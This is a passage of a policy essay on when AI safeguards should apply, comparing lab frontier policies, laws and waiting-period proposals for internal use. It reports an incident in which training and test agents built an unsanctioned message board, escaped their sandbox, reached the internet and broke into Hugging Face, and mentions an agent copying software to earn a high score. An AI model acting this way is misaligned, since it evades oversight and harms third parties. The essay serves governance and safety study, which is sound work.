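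The word "expect" allows a forecast to trigger the threshold before any acceleration has appeared. Anthropic declared it met on that basis in November 2026. But version 3.4 also specified that progress has to speed up overall. Suppose research would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI kept it steady. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though research was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI.

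Crossing this threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic's plan for this level includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and outside review of its published risk assessments. It recommends stronger protections for the industry as a whole, such as security against the most capable states, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now promises a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of all its competitors with a model at this level and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor at this level can make such a case and Anthropic has not matched their protections.

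Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can keep using the model in the meantime.

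### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from a research agent that outperforms human scientists or from a sustained fivefold speed-up, in which an improvement that took a whole model generation in 2024 takes about four weeks.

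METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's general rule that a model at the High threshold needs appropriate security during development and other safeguards before deployment, whereas a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has said it will halt further development until it has worked out what those Critical safeguards should be. Its framework also covers important agents that the company uses only in-house.

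Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2025, likewise separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation threshold, as quoted by Pistillo, if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Google bases its security for model weights on these thresholds. It also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before public release. For advanced research abilities, it also does this before large-scale internal use.

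Under these definitions, safeguards could take effect at very different dates. Anthropic's acceleration threshold can be met by a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet seen, while OpenAI's measure of speed requires a fivefold gain that has lasted for months. Google's acceleration threshold also requires an effect that has already happened, although the company runs tests meant to warn it in advance. Google's automation threshold is harder to reach than Anthropic's on cost, because a model that did the work at four times the price would satisfy only Anthropic's. But Anthropic's requires the model to replace every researcher and research engineer, while Google's requires it to replace only a team.

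Six of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 did not cover automated AI research. These included the policies of Meta, xAI and Nvidia, three companies that later signed the White House Accord. Meta has since published a new framework.

### Which duties can stop internal use

The table lists the main duties at each stage. The RAISE Act duties apply from January 2027, and the commitments in the last four rows are voluntary.

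| Law or policy | Training | Internal use | Public release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ operations; keep risks acceptable | Keep risks acceptable, if the Act covers the model | Give the AI Office a detailed report on the model | Code signatories make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
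| California SB 53 | Follow a published framework, including security for unreleased weights | Send the state a risk summary, normally every three months | Publish a transparency report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Follow a published framework | Send the state a risk summary every three months | Publish a transparency report | Report within 72 hours |
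| White House Accord | Monitor capabilities and alignment | Maintain controls during deployment | Maintain controls during deployment | Fix the problems that checks identify |
| Anthropic | Delay only in two competitive situations | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding an internal model significantly riskier | Publish an analysis of a significantly more capable model | No set deadline; later Risk Reports cover changes in protections |
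| OpenAI | High: security. Critical: full safeguards or a halt | Apply the framework to important in-house agents | High: safeguards before deployment | No set deadline |
| Google DeepMind | Match security to the model's abilities | Review a safety case before large-scale use, for advanced research abilities | Review a safety case | No set deadline |

In the EU, the Code's rule on acceptable risk is the clearest legal ground for stopping internal use. A signatory that judged a research model's risks unacceptable would have to reduce them or stop using the model. The AI Office could challenge that judgment, but its power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the EU market, and it is disputed whether an in-house model is on that market.

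SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which can restrict internal use of a model even though neither law requires official approval for it. If a company's framework says it will not use a model internally without certain protections, doing so would violate the law. The company can avoid this by promising less or by openly changing the framework first. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce every commitment in the policy.

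Kwon and Casper identify two further weaknesses in the laws. Companies change internal systems continuously, with new training, tools and permissions, but the laws rely on assessments at fixed points. California does not specify which changes require a new disclosure between summaries. The EU Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides what is material. Regulators also have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist. They can examine a public product and hear complaints from its users, but almost everything they know about an in-house model comes from its developer. By contrast, nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. A federal bill from 2025 would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they could enforce it only after a company released a model.

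Summaries every three months may also arrive too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available in-house for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If a company files a summary on 1 January, starts using a similar model the next day and releases it six weeks later, the next summary is due on 1 April, nearly seven weeks after the release. The paper recommends a new report, including an argument that the model is safe to use, whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. Anthropic's 30-day rule comes closer to this than the state laws do, but the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model is riskier, which may be some time after its researchers start using it.

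## The case for safeguards before or during training

The main reason to have safeguards in force from the start of training is that the company then has a model to contain and weights to protect. Thieves can copy the checkpoints during training, and the model may do damage before anyone has decided what to use it for.

Another reason for safeguards before or during training is that stopping takes time. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Westover wrote the piece for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down.

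Thieves may want a company's training methods as well as its model weights. They could use those methods to build a similar model on other computers, even if the company had decided that its own version was too dangerous to use, or had never built one. Westover therefore thinks that a company's security should affect how fast it develops AI, whatever its current models can do. But Westover accepts that a company with poor security might do better to continue until its models can help secure its systems, and stop then.

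### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The trouble had started two months earlier, during training.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept working and eventually tried and failed to get onto the internet. On 12 May, an agent in another run left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the leaders responsible for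 security incidents still did not know about the message board in early July.

The next warnings came during testing. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July the agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers.

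Hugging Face recognised the attack first. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to the blogger Willison. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its investigators to the agents. They connected the agents with the breach on 20 July, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

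Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller share. Forlini reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Training probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more often and communicated more often without permission. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high score. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to cheat if the scoring does not catch the cheating.

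It is less clear that OpenAI should have avoided training the model altogether. The company monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during many of its training runs, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. Both findings come from tests run after the breach, when investigators knew what to look for, but they suggest that better safeguards during training and testing could have prevented it without a ban on training.

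The New York Times reported that two employees had also given OpenAI executives a more general warning months earlier, saying they were worried about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly so that models could come out on time, according to a passage quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

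### Why a test of the finished model would have come too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI also never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it.

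Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, also objects to relying on the final checkpoint. By then, a misaligned model might already have tampered with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company, including whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot check these factors. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in actual use.

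Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates of the incident support it. In November 2026, Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for undermining oversight, and how models behave in tests and internal use. Although a company knows its own training runs better than any outsider could, Apollo argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one specialist team could do it for several companies.

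### Anthropic's promise not to train without safeguards

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out a series of capability levels, each with its own required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised at the time to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up.

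The second version, from October 2024, kept this commitment and applied it to automated AI research. A model that could independently do complex AI research would need much stronger security, possibly at the fourth level or higher. At the time, all of Anthropic's models were at the second level.

On 24 February 2026, after 29 months, Anthropic replaced the promise with version 3.0 of its policy, which contained a safety roadmap, published risk reports and commitments that depended on what competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

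The promise failed, but not because Anthropic had found early safeguards useless. A company that pauses alone takes all the losses from the pause, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. The less its rivals do, the more it loses by keeping its promise. This is a good reason to doubt voluntary promises to stop training, and also the usual economic argument for a rule that applies to every company.

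### The delay from November 2026 to January 2027

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a training run to improve security and alignment. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

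The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this figure is slightly too low, but it is still a small fraction of six weeks. The delay holds up one training run while the company's other research continues. Staff and agents can keep improving the data, code and training methods, and the model will benefit from that work when pretraining begins.

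Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, a whistleblower would probably come forward.

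Even if the estimate is right, the number of days lost is a poor measure of the delay's value, because its main purpose was to let Anthropic improve security before there were new weights to steal. If security is better by January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Otherwise, a delay of a few days will have achieved very little.

Amodei now proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model, and would let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports both ideas, although he expects officials and companies to disagree about which risks are unacceptable.

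### A pause first, then negotiation

The AI Futures Project would go much further. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

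Westover points out that a promise to stop once AI becomes dangerous is hard to believe, whereas a company that stops now makes a sacrifice that everyone can see. A pause that begins only when danger is close could also take governments by surprise and leave them too little time to reach an agreement.

Westover also doubts that regulators could wait and judge each model individually. Under that approach, a company would have to convince outside auditors that its model was safe or else halt development. But nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable of serious harm. Westover expects auditors under commercial and political pressure to approve dangerous models anyway. A simple limit on research would not require auditors to judge whether a model is safe.

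Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit of this kind. Companies would record how they use all their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. From January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. In their illustration, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research and moves most of that share to serving customers and to safety work. They estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid recursive self-improvement, by about a year. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details. They also think that a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the time to agree on something more lasting. Westover would allow a stricter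 cap, perhaps one that leaves no computing power for AI research.

Some support for slowing down comes from inside the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for an immediate pause.

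Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can develop AI safely if they slow down enough, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states develop it first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also favours controlling the speed of development, and thinks that stopping and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. If a year or two of careful work were enough, his case for stopping now would be much weaker.

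### Can anyone judge a model before it exists?

A safeguard that applies before training has to rely on a forecast, unless it applies to every model. Companies can forecast some things well by training smaller models first. Suppose a run of 10²³ operations ends with a loss of 2.10 and a run of 10²⁴ ends with 2.02. Suppose also that the company estimates from earlier experience that the lowest achievable loss is 1.70. The gap above that minimum fell by a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.32. If it falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing power, a run of 10²⁶ operations should end at about 1.70 + 0.32 × 0.8² = 1.90.

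It is harder to predict what a model with a loss of 1.90 will be able to do. If a research task has 100 steps and every step has to go right, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the task about 5% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 37%, and at 99.5%, it is 61%. A small and predictable improvement in each step can therefore turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. A company that doesn't know exactly where its next model will fall in this range could easily be wrong about whether the model is dangerous.

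Still, capabilities can sometimes be forecast. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It was harder to foresee that the models would do it without being asked.

The EU's trigger is computing power, which is easy to estimate in advance and audit afterwards. But it is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a worse one for how it will behave. The research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much less.

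A fixed threshold also weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations this year with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. A limit on a single training run would also miss the computing power a company uses to run experiments, produce training data and operate its own research agents. Larsen and Dean count all of these towards their cap, although they admit many uses are hard to classify.

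A further objection is that models gain much of their ability after pretraining. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, notes that new tools, specialised training and longer inputs can add abilities, even after release. The misbehaviour in the OpenAI case also appeared after pretraining, during reinforcement learning, so a single check before pretraining would have missed it.

The best response is to check models more than once. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI, at the end of August 2026 it was still holding back its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller models to see how they behaved. Results from a small run can justify starting a bigger one, but some behaviour may appear only at full scale.

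For this reason, companies also need tests during the main run. UK AISI suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the best previous models. A company could also test on a fixed schedule, such as after one-sixteenth, one-eighth, one-quarter and one-half of the run, and again at the end. This would take only five rounds of tests, and after the first round, the model would never have used more than twice as much computing power as the last version tested. Because early checkpoints tend to understate a model's final abilities, the company should stop well short of the level it considers dangerous.

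Security is the easiest safeguard to justify before training because it does not depend on an accurate forecast of what the model will be able to do. If a company protects its weights and isolates its training machines, and the model proves harmless, it has wasted some money but still has the model. A ban on training is the hardest safeguard to justify because, if the forecast of harm was mistaken, the company has lost the model and its benefits.

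OpenAI now bases some safeguards on the type of work and others on the model's abilities. It is building more isolated environments for any work that runs code written by a model, whatever the model's abilities. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. When the most serious alerts go off, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Isolation alone would not be enough, because OpenAI had tested the environment that its agents escaped from and believed it was secure.

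## The case for a check before internal use

Once a company has trained a model, it can test that model instead of relying on a forecast. Before internal use, the model has not yet written code or produced data for its successor, so the company can keep it switched off without having to undo any of its work. Supporters of a check before internal use think these reasons make this the best time for the main safeguard.

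Stix and colleagues distinguish between giving staff or other AI systems access to an internal model and applying that model to high-value work, such as automating AI research. A company that checks a model before internal use can set different limits on each. For example, it might let ten testers try a new model but deny the model access to the code for the next training run.

METR argued that testing just before public release would come too late to prevent misuse and sabotage inside the company. Apollo Research warns that by then a misaligned model might also have started a "rogue deployment", running inside the company beyond its staff's control. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use.

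A false alarm at this stage also does less harm than a mistaken ban on training. If a company keeps a harmless model out of research for two months, it loses only the extra progress it would have made in that time by using the new model instead of the old one.

### From a company's own review to a legal waiting period

Anthropic has its own process for reviewing models before it deploys them internally. In autumn 2026 it also postponed full internal deployment of one of its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

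On 30 November, Anthropic added a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The restriction does not cover other work, so staff could still ask the model to look for security flaws on its first day. Anthropic imposes the rule on itself, but METR's embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, may be able to see whether it complies.

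Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could then lengthen it substantially. In the passage that Lifland quotes, a company that has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it during the wait to make future frontier models more capable. The risk assessments and blocking powers that Amodei proposes for training would also apply to internal use.

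The Straits Times attributes the difference between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei answers that the period may grow, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. He also hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, pushing rivals to copy them. But a rival could use the 14 days to catch up. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

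The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months ago could conduct or assist AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) describes a version based on ability instead of age, in which a company could use a new model for research if it was no more capable than the models the company had trained several months earlier. This would let researchers switch to a newer, cheaper model of the same ability. The paper also considers a freeze, which would bar every model above a chosen level of capability from AI research until someone raised the level, rather than for a set time.

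### Should a model be public before it does research?

Jacob Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. Anyone can see whether a model is public, although an inspector would still have to check that staff were not using an unreleased one. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough on its own, but thinks it would preserve companies' revenue and the American lead over China.

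In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) combines this idea with Amodei's waiting period. A model would have to be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. The company could take as long as it needed to prepare the release. The public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own.

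Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. A public release requires safeguards against misuse, a user interface, legal work and training for everyday tasks such as designing slides. None of this helps a company automate its research. The leading company may also expect to earn far less by selling access to its current model than by being first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, warns against holding back a release without also delaying development and internal deployment. If a company delays only the release, its research can continue at full speed while the public sees less of it.

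Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor, because if a company's monitors cannot catch a customer making a bioweapon, they cannot be trusted to catch agents poisoning the next model's training data. This argument is convincing when the danger comes from the model's own goals, but less so when it comes from users. A model that will help anyone make a weapon is a serious threat in public, where a malicious user can try thousands of prompts, but a company with carefully chosen staff might use the same model for research quite safely.

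Anthropic, for example, has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts at misuse. Under Brinton's or Patel's rule, it would also have to keep those models out of research. That would slow research, but it would give the company a new reason to release a model before the classifiers were ready.

### How a waiting period would work in practice

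Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) sets out a more detailed scheme. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. A company can therefore register an exact version of a model with an auditor without handing the model over.

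Under Wang's rule, a company may use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days after it files the hash. A legislature would set the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of ability are exempt. A company that wrongly says its model is not covered would face a penalty.

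Suppose a company's best model, Alder 3, has already completed the legal waiting period of 30 days. The company starts training Alder 4 on 1 March 2027.

| Checkpoint of Alder 4 | Company files the hash | Internal use can begin |
|---|---|---|
| A, at the end of pretraining | 12 April | 12 May |
| B, after some reinforcement learning | 10 May | 9 June |
| C, the finished model | 1 June | 1 July |

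Checkpoint A is substantially more capable than Alder 3, so the rule applies to all of Alder 4. Training continues while testers examine A, because further training of the same weights does not count as internal use. On 20 May, testers find that B sometimes reports success on coding tasks it has failed. Engineers change the rest of the training to correct this, and C no longer shows the fault. A separate 30-day wait still applies to C, because its weights are different from B's.

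Researchers can use B from 9 to 30 June. If the company had registered only the finished model, researchers would have had to use Alder 3 until July. The scheme therefore rewards a company for submitting checkpoints early and often, which also lets testers see how the model's behaviour changes during training.

Suppose that on 15 June a model is attacking hospitals and C is the only one that can counter it. The auditor could authorise C by name for that incident alone. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision.

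Wang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint during each wait, but rejected the idea because it would encourage companies to take fewer checkpoints for testing. Companies would also keep improving their training methods during the pause, so capabilities could jump when training resumed.

The proposals differ most in what a company may still do with a new model:

| Proposal | What starts the clock | Forbidden until it ends | Still allowed | Who checks |
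|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | No set period; the review comes before internal deployment | Internal deployment | Testing | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | End of training | Research aimed at improving future models | Other internal work | Anthropic |
| Amodei's law, 60 to 90 days | End of training | Enhancing future frontier models | Other internal work | A qualified agency |
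| Wang's scheme, 10 to 90 days | Filing a checkpoint's hash | All internal use except safety testing | Further training; authorised emergency use | An auditor |
| AI Futures Project's nine-month lag | End of training | Conducting or assisting AI research | Other work | An inspector would need reliable training dates |
| Brinton's rule | No set period; the ban ends at public release | Internal research | Preparing the release | The public can see releases, but not in-house use |
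| Patel's rule, 90 days | Public release | Building a successor | Public use | The public can see releases, but not in-house use |

### How much would a wait slow progress?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress may speed up. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk.

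The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose people alone would need 12 months to develop each new model. A company starts with a model that does not speed up research. Its next three models let it do research two, three and four times as fast as people could alone. With no waiting period, the company can use each of the three as soon as it is ready, so developing their successors takes 6, 4 and 3 months, or 13 months in total.

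If the company must wait two months before using each new model, it starts each round with the older one. In the first round, it does two months' worth of work during the wait and the remaining ten months' worth in five months, so the round takes seven months instead of six. The other two rounds take about 4.7 and 3.5 months. The total is about 15.2 months, so the three waits, which last six months altogether, delay the company by just over two months.

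If the old model makes research *s*₀ times as fast as people alone and the new one makes it *s*₁ times as fast, a wait of *w* months sets research back by *w*(1 − *s*₀/*s*₁) months. The company loses half the wait when the new model doubles the speed of research, and a quarter when it raises the speed from three to four times that of people alone. If research had to stop during the wait, the company would lose the full two months in either case. The total delay can still be longer than a single wait, as in Gould and Bostock's results, because the company has to wait again for each new model.

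Lifland used the same AI Futures model to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, which is still more than Lifland expects from Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. These estimates are close to Gould and Bostock's, but they come from the same model, so they are not independent evidence.

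Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a company's models, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements, so some would probably be exempt. The AI Futures model also assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, regardless of AI progress.

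The forecast also depends on how quickly AI learns to judge research. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) changed the model so that AI gets better at recognising whether an experiment measures something of real value only one-sixth as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. This skill is hard to train because the results are hard to score. Bodkin's model predicted that AI would outperform top experts in June 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2029 at the slower one. That 20-month difference is nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. Their figure of 126 days is therefore much less certain than it looks, but the reason for the limited effect does not depend on the exact number.

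A nine-month lag would leave researchers with a much weaker model. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a model 14 days behind the newest one can do tasks about 92% as long. The figure falls to about 71% at 60 days and about 21% at nine months. Lifland and Dean rate lags and freezes as about as good as a cap on computing power for AI research, or slightly worse. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits.

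### Slowing research and gaining time to test

A waiting period that hardly slows progress may still be useful for testing. A 60-day wait gives testers 60 days with each new model before the company uses it for research, whether the wait delays superintelligence by 126 days or not at all. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, which doesn't interfere with testing and makes the wait easier for a company to accept.

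A company could also test the model for two days of a 60-day wait and leave it idle for the other 58, which would still slow its research. A ban on capabilities research alone would allow this, so a wait intended for testing also needs a duty to test. Amodei's plan would require government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models.

A fixed wait also ends on the same day whether the tests go well or badly. Wang notes that a rule could instead keep a model out of use until the company meets some condition. The test results would then matter more, but someone would have to decide whether the condition had been met, and Westover expects that auditors under commercial pressure would approve dangerous models. A minimum wait that an agency can extend when tests find a specific fault would avoid some of this difficulty, because the agency would not have to certify that every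 model was safe. A bad result could still keep a model out of research.

### Where does "use" begin?

A company could ask a new model to produce training data, grade another model's answers or repair the software that runs its computers, and call none of this research. Amodei's wording covers work that enhances future models. That should include producing training data, but other cases are harder to classify. For example, code that makes a training run easier to monitor may also make it faster. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies have used models for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that the law needs to distinguish these jobs from a model building its own successor.

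Wang's rule avoids most arguments about purpose because it forbids everything except safety testing. An auditor could check which weights were running and who was using them, without working out why. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, since staff would also have to wait to ask a new model routine questions. But the previous model can answer most of those, so the wait should do little harm.

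A harder problem is that a model can do damage during training or testing, when all of these proposals allow it to run. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. No wait before internal use would have prevented that, and a longer test period might have given the agents more time to try. A waiting period therefore also requires isolated machines and monitoring from the start of training. The wait can then keep a model that has behaved badly in tests from getting broader access to the company's systems.

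Wang's exemption for further training may also leave a loophole. Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks, and a company could choose real research problems as the tasks and keep the solutions. A rule could close it by counting the model's work as internal use whenever staff take the work out of the training environment for another purpose.

### Small changes and continuous training

Because any change to the weights changes the hash, a strict rule makes a company restart the 30-day wait after even a tiny correction. Suppose testers find a fault in checkpoint C on day 29 and engineers fix it on day 30. The company has to wait another 30 days to use the corrected model, although it could use the faulty one immediately. A company in a hurry might therefore prefer not to fix the fault.

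Wang lists the option of counting the time a very similar version has already waited towards a new version's wait. This is risky because a small change to the weights can make a large difference to behaviour, and an auditor cannot tell from two hashes how similar the models are. A safer compromise would be to give corrected versions a shorter wait, perhaps five days, and repeat the tests most likely to reveal new problems. Researchers could use an earlier approved checkpoint in the meantime.

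Companies might also avoid a rule that covers only significant improvements by making many small improvements instead. Suppose a model has to wait if it is at least 10% more capable than the comparison model, on some agreed scale, and each new version is 4% better than the last. If the law compares each version with the one just before it, none ever has to wait. Wang's rule compares each version with the last model to complete a wait. The third version after that model would be about 12.5% better than it, so it would have to wait.

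If models eventually learn continuously from their work, there may be no finished model to test. The company could still freeze a copy, register it, test it and use only that copy for research while another copy continued to learn. Staff would always work with a model at least one waiting period old. This would be inconvenient, but testers would still see each version before the rest of the company depended on it, which is the main benefit of the check.

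### Does waiting hold back safety research?

The newest model may be the best tool for finding faults in AI systems, including its successor. Under Wang's rule, it could not help with safety research during the wait, because the exemption covers only safety testing. Anthropic's narrower wait allows other research, although safety work can also make models more capable.

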